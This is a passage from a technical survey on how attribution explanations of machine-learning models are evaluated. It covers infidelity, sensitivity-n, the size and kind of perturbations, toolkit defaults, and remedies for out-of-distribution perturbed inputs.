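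To prove it, they find the input in the whole domain where the explanation is most wrong. They draw a straight line from the original input to that point and define the new neighbourhood as uniform sampling along the line. The largest loss on the line equals the explanation's worst loss anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), because no linear model has a smaller worst loss.

They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. The theorem gives this little support, though it may be good advice. The proof never uses the assumption that the explanation does well in the first neighbourhood, so the result holds for every explanation. It amounts to little more than the fact that a linear function cannot match a non-linear one everywhere.

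The choice of perturbations can matter very little, as a simple model shows. Suppose the output equals x up to x = 100 and stays at 100 from there to x = 1,000. At x = 50, a slope of 1 correctly predicts the effect of small noise, of moving the input by up to 50 in either direction, and of removing the feature. The theorem's bad neighbourhood runs from 50 to 1,000, and at its upper end this explanation predicts an output of 1,000 instead of 100. The theorem is correct, but the slope of 1 is accurate in all the neighbourhoods that an evaluator would be likely to choose for this input.

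The theorem also concerns the largest loss, whereas infidelity is an average. An explanation that fails only near the far end of the line could still have a low average loss. Sampling mostly near the worst point would fix this, but the samples would then hardly form a neighbourhood of the original input.

The theorem does not settle whether reasonable neighbourhoods give different rankings, which depends on the model. For the three-feature model in the previous section, one method ranks above another when single features are removed and below it when pairs are removed.

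As a further illustration, Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 national statistics. For each method, they took the features it ranked lowest and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. If the method is good, these changes should have little effect on the output. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion-1, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best with noise.

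The same split can appear in a linear model, where d(f, G) is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. In the investment model from the first section, the gradient ranks the first investment lowest, while gradient × input ranks the second investment lowest. Removing the first investment changes the output by 105,000 dollars and removing the second changes it by 10,000, so gradient × input wins the removal test. The same amount of noise changes the output almost ten times as much when added to the second investment as when added to the first, so the gradient wins the noise test.

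The experiment may therefore mostly reflect the difference between local and baseline-oriented scores. Infidelity can avoid this problem if its formula handles each kind of score differently. Both explanations of the investment model then have zero infidelity, whether the perturbation adds noise or removes inputs.

### Choosing a method by whether it recovers simple models

Since no explanation is best everywhere, Han and colleagues propose a different criterion, model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear model to return that model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so they fail when features are continuous.

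For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods, or integrated gradients and gradient × input without the final multiplication. For binary data they recommend the removal methods, since noise makes no sense for a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

In a linear model, failing this criterion is only a matter of units. The scores of 105,000 and 10,000 for the investment model are correct baseline-oriented scores, and dividing them by the amounts invested gives the weights. The failure is more serious for f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, where the output is zero at both the input and the baseline. A removal method gives the feature a score of zero, although the slope at the input is about −3.14. Removal compares the outputs only at these two points, so it cannot detect what the function does between them.

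An evaluator cannot use model recovery to choose perturbations. A linear model has the same weights at every noise level, so a method that recovers them at one level recovers them at all levels. The criterion gives no basis for choosing a level for a non-linear model, and Han and colleagues leave that choice to the user.

### Why SmoothGrad wins under Gaussian noise

Yeh and colleagues compared their optimal explanation to SmoothGrad. For independent Gaussian noise centred on the input, the two are identical. The noise has the same standard deviation σ in every feature, so E[I Iᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix, and the formula for the scores with the lowest infidelity becomes

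φ* = E[I Δ] / σ² = −E[I f(x − I)] / σ²

The term with f(x) has dropped out because f(x) is constant and the noise averages to zero.

The next step uses Stein's lemma, which states that for Gaussian noise and a suitably well-behaved function h,

E[I h(I)] = σ² E[∇h(I)]

In one dimension, this is integration by parts. The Gaussian density p has derivative p′(u) = −u p(u)/σ², so u p(u) can be replaced by −σ² p′(u), and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to h. Here h(I) = f(x − I), whose gradient with respect to I is −∇f(x − I). The two minus signs cancel, leaving

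φ* = E[∇f(x − I)]

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With enough samples, no other attribution can have lower infidelity under the same noise.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) uses Stein's lemma to prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected output. C-LIME's regression includes an intercept and infidelity has none, but this doesn't change the scores because the noise averages to zero. The proof also covers noise correlated between features.

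With a limited number of samples, the two methods can still differ. SmoothGrad gets a whole gradient from each noisy input, while C-LIME gets one output value. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments. A test with Gaussian noise could therefore rank SmoothGrad above C-LIME simply because C-LIME had too few samples.

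SmoothGrad has an advantage only when the noise is centred on the input. With the noisy baseline that Yeh and colleagues used on MNIST, the optimised explanation had less than a third of SmoothGrad's infidelity.

### How large the perturbations should be

Even if two evaluators both use Gaussian noise, the size of the noise can decide which explanation wins. Consider a straight line with a fine ripple:

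f(x) = x + 0.1 · sin(100x)

At x = 0 the gradient is 11, but over longer distances the output rises by about 1 for each unit of x. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise gives the score with the lowest infidelity:

φ* = 1 + 10 · e^(−5000σ²)

The table compares two explanations, the gradient of 11 and the overall slope of 1. The one closer to φ* has the lower infidelity.

| Noise σ | Best score φ* | Better explanation |
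|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.95 | Gradient |
| 0.01 | 7.07 | Gradient |
| 0.02 | 2.35 | Overall slope |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | Overall slope |

The ranking of the two explanations switches at σ ≈ 0.012, about a fifth of the length of one ripple. One explanation is accurate for changes much smaller than a ripple, and the other for changes much larger.

Very small perturbations are therefore risky because they reward the gradient, which may contain no information about the model at any other input. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Suppose someone knows what class of functions the model belongs to and its prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be. The paper measures complexity by how well the functions in the set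 can fit random labels.

They prove that the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Take any such function that fits a set of random labels. We can bend it in a tiny region around the input to give it the required gradient there, without changing its value at any labelled point. The functions with that gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set of functions can. The same holds for lines with small ripples, like the one in the example.

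The gradient becomes informative if its size and its rate of change across inputs are both bounded. Bounding its size alone is not enough. It is also informative when accompanied by a guarantee that it changes slowly within a stated radius of the input. Low infidelity for noise of a stated size gives similar but weaker support, because it limits the average error over a region rather than describing a single point. Günther and colleagues expect many of their negative results to extend to SmoothGrad when the smoothing region is small.

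These results describe what is possible within a class of functions. A particular trained network may be much smoother than the worst functions in its class, in which case its gradient is more informative.

Large perturbations have the opposite problem. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the best score under Gaussian noise is 3 + 3σ². This score is 3.03 at σ = 0.1 and 15 at σ = 2, although removing the feature lowers the output by only 1. At σ = 2, the score mostly reflects how steep the function is far from the input.

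Larger noise also raises the error floor caused by curvature and interactions. For a quadratic model, doubling the noise makes this floor four times as large relative to the part of the output change that additive scores can predict. When the noise changes thousands of features at once, many small interactions can add to the floor.

Larger noise makes SmoothGrad's explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the rate at which the explanation changes with the input is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the noise level. Doubling the noise therefore halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider region around the input.

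An explanation that covers a wide region of inputs can still be uninformative. SHAP, the family of methods based on Shapley values, averages the model's output over much of the input space. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not when depth is unrestricted.

### The settings people use

Software toolkits differ in how much of this choice they leave to the user. Captum has no default perturbation for infidelity, so the user must supply one, but for max-sensitivity it defaults to uniform noise of at most 0.02 per feature. AttriBench, a library for comparing attribution methods, also requires users to specify the perturbations and how many to draw. It accepts several kinds at once and reports infidelity separately for each.

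Quantus, a toolkit with more than 30 evaluation metrics, supplies defaults, as does PnPXAI, another toolkit.

| Toolkit and test | Perturbations per input | Default change |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, infidelity | 10 | None; the user supplies it |
| Quantus, infidelity | 10 | Black baseline |
| Quantus, faithfulness correlation | 100 | Set 224 features to black |
| PnPXAI, version of faithfulness correlation | 150 | Gaussian noise of scale 0.2, with a zero baseline for masked parts of a grid |

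The default of 224 features is about 29% of an MNIST digit but less than half a percent of a standard photograph, and it can't be used on a table with only 20 columns. Ten perturbations are very few for infidelity because they give only ten equations. An explanation with hundreds of free scores can usually satisfy all ten exactly and still be wrong about every other perturbation. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* warns that the baseline, the subset size and the number of runs are likely to affect faithfulness correlation.

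Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) show in *VARSHAP* that the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. VARSHAP scores a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of the output under local noise. They compared eight versions of three methods on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease records. For faithfulness correlation, they drew 100 subsets of six features and replaced them with either uniform or black baseline values. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best and 8 is worst.

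| Method | Uniform baseline | Black baseline |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, replacing features with sampled data | 2.13 | 6.63 |
| VARSHAP, three versions | 2.50 to 2.75 | 4.75 to 5.38 |
| KernelSHAP, replacing features with zero | 5.63 | 3.75 |
| LIME, three versions | 6.38 to 7.50 | 3.13 to 3.88 |

The four best explanations with the uniform baseline are the four worst with the black one. The two versions of KernelSHAP are useful to compare because they differ only in what replaces a removed feature. The version that inserts varied values does better when the test also inserts varied values, and the version that inserts zeros does better with a black baseline, as we would expect if the charge of circularity is right.

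Gajewski and colleagues took their settings from the original papers and an earlier benchmark, then adjusted them to get a suitable spread of scores. A wide spread makes methods easier to tell apart, but it does not show that six is the right number of features. Six is more than half of the 11 features in the wine data but less than a tenth of the 64 pixels in a digit.

Ancona and colleagues sampled features uniformly, and Yeh and colleagues used squares and noisy baselines. Both groups gave reasons for their choices based on what the test should measure. Their arguments justify the kind of perturbation, but not a particular square size or noise level.

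### Optimising an explanation for the metric

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, use infidelity to construct explanations. They compute several attributions of the same prediction and average them, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each image, they choose the weights that minimise infidelity, average sensitivity or the sum of the two. Average sensitivity is a variant of max-sensitivity that takes the mean change in the explanation instead of the largest.

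An average of attribution methods can have lower infidelity than any of them alone because their errors partly cancel. For the product of two features, occlusion-1 gives each feature a score of 1 and the Shapley value gives ½. Weighting occlusion-1 by one third and the Shapley value by two thirds gives ⅔, the score that minimises infidelity when all three possible removals are equally likely.

The combined scores predict the output better but are harder to interpret. A score of ⅔ is neither the effect of removing one feature nor its average effect over all orders. The two scores also add up to 4/3, although the total change is 1.

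Decker and colleagues perturbed each photograph by replacing 20% of it with a blurred copy. They fitted the weights on 50 perturbations per image and tested them on 200 new ones. On all five networks, the combination optimised for infidelity did 7% to 13% better than the best of the seven individual methods. On the ResNet-18 network, infidelity fell from 2.92 for SmoothGrad, the best single method, to 2.60. Faithfulness correlation, which they had not optimised, also improved slightly, from 0.459 for Grad-CAM to 0.481.

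They then kept the weights fitted with blurring and tested them with other replacements on ResNet-18, using a different set of seven methods. They also tried ROAD, a form of ranked deletion that removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the change in the model's confidence. Lower values are better in every column.

| Explanation | Infidelity, zero baseline | Infidelity, mean baseline | Confidence change, top 10% removed |
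|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method in each column | 3.14 | 3.10 | −3.09 |
| Optimised for infidelity | 2.82 | 2.78 | −2.66 |
| Optimised for average sensitivity | 2.97 | 2.93 | −3.36 |
| Optimised for both | 2.83 | 2.80 | −3.30 |

The improvement in infidelity was about 10% with the new baselines, almost as large as with the original ones. On ranked deletion, however, the combination optimised for infidelity did worse than guided backpropagation alone. This was also true when the top 20% or 30% of pixels were removed. The combination optimised only for stability did best on ranked deletion.

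### Held-out perturbations

Infidelity can still be a fair test of an explanation that was optimised for it, if the test uses different perturbations. In the same way, a regression model that minimises squared error on one set of data can be fairly judged by squared error on another. Han and colleagues recommend dividing perturbations into training, validation and test sets. They know of no LIME implementation that does this, so LIME may overfit to a small number of perturbations.

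The risk of overfitting depends on how many numbers the method can adjust. Decker and colleagues fit seven weights to 50 perturbations, and the weights must add up to 1, so only six are free. They prove that the gap between the fitted weights and the best possible weights shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of perturbations. An explanation with a free score for every pixel needs far more data.

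Testing on new draws from the same distribution can expose overfitting, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a method suited to that distribution. SmoothGrad will still win on fresh Gaussian noise of the size it uses for smoothing. That is a success if a user wants to predict the effect of such noise, but it is no evidence that SmoothGrad would predict the effect of removing features.

A test on a different distribution can provide that evidence. In the ripple example, the score of 2.35 is optimal at σ = 0.02, but its avoidable error is still only about 1/55 of the gradient's at σ = 0.05, where the optimum is 1. KernelSHAP's second place on square removal in Yeh and colleagues' experiments is similar evidence, because KernelSHAP fits its scores to other groups of pixels.

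The blurring test also compares the individual methods more fairly, because none of the seven computes its scores by minimising error under blurring. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM had the two lowest infidelities on four of the five networks, and gradient × input was in the bottom three on all five. The two versions of KernelSHAP show that the choice of perturbations can reverse a ranking, but a method can also do well on perturbations that were not designed for it.

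Testing on a second distribution of perturbations adds more evidence the more it differs from the first. Decker and colleagues changed what replaced the missing part of the image but not the size of that part, so their results do not show whether the weights would work for much smaller or larger regions. Images with blurred, black or average-coloured patches are also all unlike ordinary photographs, so an explanation could do well on all three by describing how the network reacts to damaged images.

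## Whether random perturbations escape the off-distribution objection

Sensitivity-n and infidelity judge attribution scores by how well they predict the model's outputs on damaged images. The off-distribution objection is that these outputs may be accidents of training, so scores that predict them well may reveal little about how the model made the original prediction.

### Outputs that the training data never settled

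The usual objection, which Hooker and colleagues argued for in 2019, is that a model may do worse because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this version too weak. For a single trained model, they see no ambiguity about the cause, because replacing some features changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if trained on such inputs is, in their view, asking about a different model.

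Hase and colleagues base their version of the objection on what people expect of an explanation. Someone who reads that a word was important to a prediction will assume that the model learned from data to treat that word as evidence. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on the random seed and on what they call the model prior, the tendencies that designers build in through architecture and training settings. They call an explanation based on such outputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. The same applies to a metric that uses these outputs to grade explanations.

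One example is BERT, a language model, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the evaluator replaces the word with the placeholder that BERT uses for missing words. The placeholder never occurs in the classification training data, so that data doesn't determine the model's output for it, but every importance score depends on that output.

A linear model shows how the effect of removing a feature can depend on the random seed. Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two features are equal in every training example. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's feature, so both weights always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. One training run might end with weights of 1 and 1, and another with 6 and −4. The two models agree on all real data, but removing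 x₁ at the input (1, 1) lowers the output by 1 in the first model and by 6 in the second. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would pull the two weights together, but the effect of removing x₁ would then depend on the designer's choice of penalty.

How much the off-distribution problem matters in practice depends on the model. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) set a random 5% or 10% of the input to zero and measured classification accuracy. They repeated the test after fine-tuning each model (training it a little further) on inputs with random parts missing.

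| Model and data | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small photographs | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Vision transformer, small photographs | 50.3% | 46.2% | 39.9% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 46.9% | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 80.2% | 79.2% |

The ResNet rows strongly support the objection. Removing a random 5% of the pixels lowered the original network's accuracy by more than 16 percentage points but did not lower the fine-tuned copy's, so the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify the photographs. The original network must have failed because it had never been trained on images with holes in them. Sensitivity-n curves go much further, removing up to 80% of the features. The film-review model was hardly affected,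 however, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models this robust.

Neither paper directly measures how the seed affects explanations. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different seeds, but they report how missing words affect accuracy and metric scores, and they leave the seed's effect on the explanations themselves to future work.

### What a shared set of random inputs protects against

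Random-perturbation tests do have one advantage over ranked deletion, where a method can score well by picking deletions that make the model behave oddly. Another experiment by Hase and colleagues shows how easy this is. They looked for small sets of words that preserve a model's confidence in its prediction when the evaluator removes the rest. One of their methods, random search, tries many sets and keeps the best.

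On a collection of sentence pairs, this search found fragments on which the ordinary model was on average 1.5 points more confident than on the full text. Hase and colleagues then included fragments in the training data of a second model, which was 15.4 points less confident on the best fragments than on the full text. They conclude that such metrics are easier to optimise on inputs unlike the model's training data, because it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

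Under infidelity and sensitivity-n, an explanation's scores play no part in choosing the inputs, so it cannot gain an advantage through that choice. If the evaluator tests every method on the same inputs, any odd behaviour by the model affects them all alike. Using small noise also keeps the altered inputs close to the original. One might therefore hope that errors due to strange inputs cancel when comparing methods.

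In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues list the random-perturbation tests of Bhatt and colleagues and of Yeh and colleagues among those open to the off-distribution criticism. A small example shows why they are right.

### A duplicated feature

Suppose two features are equal in all real data, like the same income entered in two fields of a form. The model is

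f = x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂)²

The squared term is zero whenever the features are equal, so on real data the model is just x₁ + x₂, and no training example could have revealed the extra term. With a baseline of zero, removing either feature alone from the input (1, 1) raises the output from 2 to 11, because the squared term becomes 10. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

A test that removes one feature at a time therefore favours the occlusion-1 scores, (−9, −9). These scores imply that both features strongly lower the output, but the output rises when the two rise together, as they always do in real data. The Shapley value, the gradient and integrated gradients all give (1, 1), which adds up to the total change of 2.

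| Scores | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, single and joint removals |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100 | 66.7 |
| (−9, −9) | 0 | 133.3 |
| (−7/3, −7/3) | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The last column gives equal probability to removing the first feature, the second, or both. Removing both produces a realistic input, and including it helps give (1, 1) a lower infidelity than (−9, −9). Another pair of negative scores still has the lowest infidelity, because two of the three altered inputs are unrealistic. Testing all three explanations on the same inputs did not prevent the unrealistic inputs from distorting the comparison.

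The reason is that infidelity rewards closeness to the best-fitting scores, as its split into a floor and an avoidable error showed. An accident of training raises the floor, which is the same for every explanation, but it can also move the best-fitting scores. Write h for the part of the output change that comes from the accident, and let a and b be two explanations. The accident changes the difference between their infidelities, INFD(a) − INFD(b), by

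−2 (a − b)ᵀ E[I h]

This is zero for every pair of explanations only if E[I h] is zero, meaning that the accident is on average unrelated to which features the evaluator changed and by how much. Under single removals, E[I h] is far from zero. The formula gives +200 for (1, 1) against (−9, −9), so (1, 1) goes from leading by 100 to trailing by 100.

Gaussian noise does better in this example. If each feature gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the gap between the features has variance 2σ², so the squared term averages 20σ², or 0.8 at σ = 0.2. The term is equally large whichever feature ends up higher, so E[I h] is zero and the best-fitting scores are the correct (1, 1).

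The accident still makes the test much less informative. At σ = 0.2, the correct explanation has an infidelity of 1.92, and an explanation that gives both features a score of zero has 2.00. With only a few perturbations, chance could easily reverse such a small difference. At σ = 0.02, the values are about 0.0002 and 0.0010, which are much easier to tell apart.

Smaller noise helps here because the accidental term is curved, so its effect shrinks faster than the rest of the output change. The effect of a linear term does not. For example, the model with weights 6 and −4 can be written as x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂), where the last term is also zero on all real data. Its gradient is (6, −4), and the test rates these scores above (1, 1) whatever the size of the noise. Small noise keeps the altered input near the original, but if the noise is independent, it still makes the two features differ, which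 they never do in the data.

### Networks with known answers

Nobody knows which of a trained network's outputs are accidental. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. Training a network on artificial data wouldn't have been enough, because the network may solve the task in an unintended way. They demonstrate this with a network that reached perfect accuracy on pictures containing two relevant objects but ignored the object in the centre.

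Their main network takes images with patches of four colours on a dark grey background and predicts the most common of these colours. It detects each colour and counts its pixels, so the right attribution is known. Pixels of the predicted colour count for the prediction, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect.

Zhang and colleagues then added a simulated "unseen data effect". Extra channels in the network respond to any colour other than the four patch colours and the background, and feed into the counting layers through random connections. These channels are inactive on normal images, but they respond to black, the usual baseline. Black (RGB 0, 0, 0) looks nearly the same as the background (RGB 20, 20, 20), so replacing a background pixel with black should not affect the count, but in this network it does.

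They ranked eight attribution methods by how well the scores matched the known answer, then compared this ranking with those from three perturbation tests. For sensitivity-n, they used black as the baseline and averaged the correlation over all values of n. The table gives each test's reported rank correlation with the known-answer ranking.

| Test | With unseen data effect | Without it |
|---|---|---|
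| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The details don't support precise conclusions from the table, which appears to show that unseen data harms all three tests and that the random one is the most robust. For sensitivity-n, the table gives correlations of 0.65 with the effect of unseen data and 0.81 without it, but the ranks printed in the paper's appendix give 0.02 and 0.43.

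The two columns also use different reference rankings. For the condition with the effect, Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they found the pixels that support the prediction. For the condition without it, they ranked them by how well they found all relevant pixels, regardless of sign. Deletion puts the eight methods in the same order in both conditions, so its apparent improvement comes entirely from the change of reference. When both conditions use the second reference ranking, the correlation for sensitivity-n rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. The second network may still have the effect, since it keeps the extra channels, according to the appendix section whose title describes it as lacking the effect.

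The sensitivity-n ranking still changes. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, moves from sixth place to second, and Grad-CAM falls from third to sixth. DeepSHAP used black as its own baseline, so the unseen colour may have distorted its attribution scores as well as the test.

The design shows exactly how a baseline that looks harmless can corrupt a random-removal test. The numbers are less convincing, because the designers chose how strongly the extra channels interfere, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in trained networks.

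A random test can still work well when the baseline represents the absence of a feature. The same paper includes a simpler network that counts white pixels on a black background, so setting a pixel to black doesn't create an unfamiliar input. On this network, a modified version of sensitivity-n, which changes one more pixel at each step, exactly matched the known correct ranking of 11 methods.

Ordinary photographs have no such baseline. *Back to the Baseline* measured how much evidence each replacement removes, using the size of the network's logits, and how far it moves the image from real examples, using distances in the network's internal features. The tested replacements that removed information effectively made the images unrealistic, and the others left much of the information in place. Filling the gap with a generative model did not solve the problem either. As a better compromise,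 the paper proposes an artificial image optimised so that the network's last internal layer is close to zero.

### Giving strange inputs less weight

An evaluator could give more weight to the more realistic perturbed inputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, compute an "inlier score" for each altered image, using a separate network to measure how closely the image resembles the nearest class in the training data. They scale the score so that the original image gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0.

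They multiply the model's output by this score. They apply the correction to three attribution methods, occlusion, LIME and RISE (which covers random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighted by the output), and to the deletion metric. They do not apply it to infidelity or sensitivity-n, and copying it directly would cause a problem. The fall in the output would become

f(x) − s · f(x − I)

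where s is the inlier score. For a very strange input, s is near zero, so the formula records a total loss of the output whatever the model did. Strangeness then counts as lost evidence, which is the very confusion that the objection complains of.

A safer adaptation would leave the output alone and weight the squared error:

weighted infidelity = E[s · (I·φ − Δ)²] / E[s]

Here Δ is the actual fall, as before, and a strange input has little influence on the result.

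In the duplicated-feature example, the two single removals would get a weight close to zero. The joint removal would keep its weight, but it only requires the two scores to add up to 2. The scores (−9, −9) correctly fail this test, but (1, 1), (2, 0) and (6, −4) all pass, so the weighted test no longer determines how to divide the credit. With real images, large perturbations would mostly lose their weight, so the test would mainly measure the response to small changes, which is a different question (see the section on the choice of perturbations).

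The similarity score also requires training an additional model, which on four GPUs took Qiu and colleagues about 68 minutes for a dataset of around 5,000 photographs and 144 hours for ImageNet. Any mistakes this model makes about what looks realistic directly affect the evaluation.

Their results also show the risk of using one similarity score both to build an explanation and to grade it. On the smaller dataset with a VGG-16 classifier, the corrected version of RISE did 29% worse than the original on ordinary deletion and 18% better on the corrected metric. The improvement may be real, but the corrected metric can't establish that, because the metric and the method contain the same adjustment. In a separate study, 39 participants preferred the corrected heatmaps on all five qualities they were asked about, including trust and understanding. This gives the method some independent support,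 although preference is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Training the model on perturbed inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on perturbed inputs. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps the original label but has most of its words removed at random. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

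They intend the developer to use this newly trained model for the task itself, so the explanations and the tests both describe the model in use. An outside evaluator usually can't insist on that. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model purely for evaluation. Their test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to 10% of their elements removed at random.
2. Use the explanation to mark the highest-scoring elements of a test input.
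3. Remove a random half of the marked elements, but never more than 10% of the whole input. Repeat this 50 times.
4. Record the average fall in accuracy.

The limit in the third step ensures that the test removes no more of the input than the copy's fine-tuning did. The procedure combines the two families of tests, because it uses the explanation to choose a region and then picks elements within that region at random.

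To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took an existing explanation and made five worse versions by adding increasing amounts of random noise. A good test should rank the versions by the amount of noise. The table gives the results for the ResNet on small photographs, where −1 means the order is fully correct and 1 means it is fully reversed. The middle column gives the results for removing a random part of the marked elements without fine-tuning.

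| Explanation | Remove all marked elements | Remove a random part | Random part, with limit and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, squared | −0.68 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

For Grad-CAM and a related method, LayerCAM, removing all the marked elements ranked the noisier explanations higher. Random removal reduced this error but did not get the order right, and fine-tuning improved the results further. This supports the view that randomness reduces the off-distribution problem but does not solve it. Some of the benefit may also come from removing fewer elements, since random removal takes out only some of the marked ones. The check also assumes that the explanation was good before the noise was added.

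To use this remedy with infidelity, the evaluator would fine-tune a copy of the model on the same perturbations as the test. Sensitivity-n is harder to adapt because a limit of 10% would cut off most of the curve, and going further would require heavier masking during fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that heavier masking made the copy more accurate on damaged images but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions, so the copy would be less like the model under examination.

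Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes the duplicated-feature model on inputs with one of the two features removed, keeping the original labels. A flexible model would learn to rely on whichever feature is left, so removing either one from the input (1, 1) would leave its output at 2. Scores of (0, 0) would then do best on a test that removes one feature at a time. Those scores are correct for the fine-tuned copy but wrong for the original model, which adds the two features.

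Hase and colleagues made a similar criticism of an earlier proposal that used a special model for evaluation, writing that results from such a model may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the model that performs the task. The criticism applies equally to a fine-tuned copy. Cai and colleagues reduce the problem by fine-tuning only the final classification layer. This preserves the features that the original network computes, but not the way it combines them. They designed the method for a test that keeps the highest-ranked features. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training, it was about 100 times faster than retraining the whole model.

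### Drawing realistic perturbations

The evaluator can also change the perturbations instead of the model. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) replaces LIME's black or grey patches with new versions of the whole image from a generative model. One generator is a normalising flow, which converts the image into a list of random-looking numbers, shifts them, and converts the result back. The other is a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it along a slightly different route. The paper also tries in-painting, in which the diffusion model fills in only the missing segments.

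The tests used 64×64-pixel portraits of celebrities and a network that classifies hair colour. The realism of the altered portraits was measured by their distance from the training images in the internal features of a similar network.

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| In-painted segments | 418 |
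| Segments replaced by their average colour | 423 |
| Blurred segments | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Black segments | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a photograph of a truck is more like a portrait than a portrait with black segments is. The black segments also pushed the network's predictions towards black hair, so a black patch over blond hair both removes evidence of blond hair and adds evidence for another class. Replacing segments with their average colour came close to the generators with almost no computation. But Ademi and colleagues found that this method does badly on one of the two other qualities they want, variety and closeness to the original.

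Infidelity can easily use realistic perturbations. If the generator turns x into a new image x̃, the perturbation is I = x − x̃, and the formula for local scores doesn't change. Sensitivity-n is poorly suited to them because it requires removing a set of features while leaving the others unchanged.

The main drawback of realistic perturbations is that features that vary together in the data also vary together in the test. With the duplicated feature, a realistic perturbation changes both values by the same amount t and the output by 2t, so any pair of scores that adds up to 2 has zero infidelity, including (1, 1), (6, −4) and (−9, 11). In-painting has a related problem. If the evaluator removes x₁ and the generator fills it in based on x₂ = 1, x₁ will be 1 again, so nothing changes and the test provides no information. Real features are rarely exact copies, but the more closely they are related,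 the more perturbations it takes to separate their scores.

Ademi and colleagues accept this consequence. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, their generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even for a model that uses only hair. They consider this useful for discovering such correlations, and write that their method explains the model and the data distribution together. But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know which of the two features the model uses.

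The generator also needs the model's training data, or similar data, which an outside evaluator may not have. Producing 1,000 altered portraits took about 2 seconds with simple patches, 5 seconds with the flow and 35 seconds with the diffusion model. Cai and colleagues object that the evaluator loses precise control over what changes in the image. Qiu and colleagues add that an image can look plausible without being typical of the training data.

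Caution is also needed with text. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words and found that averaging over replacements suggested by a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best alternative. The best methods were using a missing-word placeholder and instructing the network to ignore the removed positions. In principle, averaging over realistic replacements should give the best guess that the remaining words allow, so the replacements were probably not realistic enough. Generators have improved greatly since 2021, but evaluators still have to check that the replacements are realistic.

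### Strange inputs as part of the audit

The remedies all assume that the evaluator should disregard or prevent the model's behaviour on strange inputs. One can also argue that this behaviour belongs in the evaluation. Hase and colleagues concede that a trained model's response to a black patch or a missing word really is its response. They object that people take the resulting scores to mean something else. An evaluator could answer this objection by describing the result accurately, for example as "how this model responds when parts of the image turn black".

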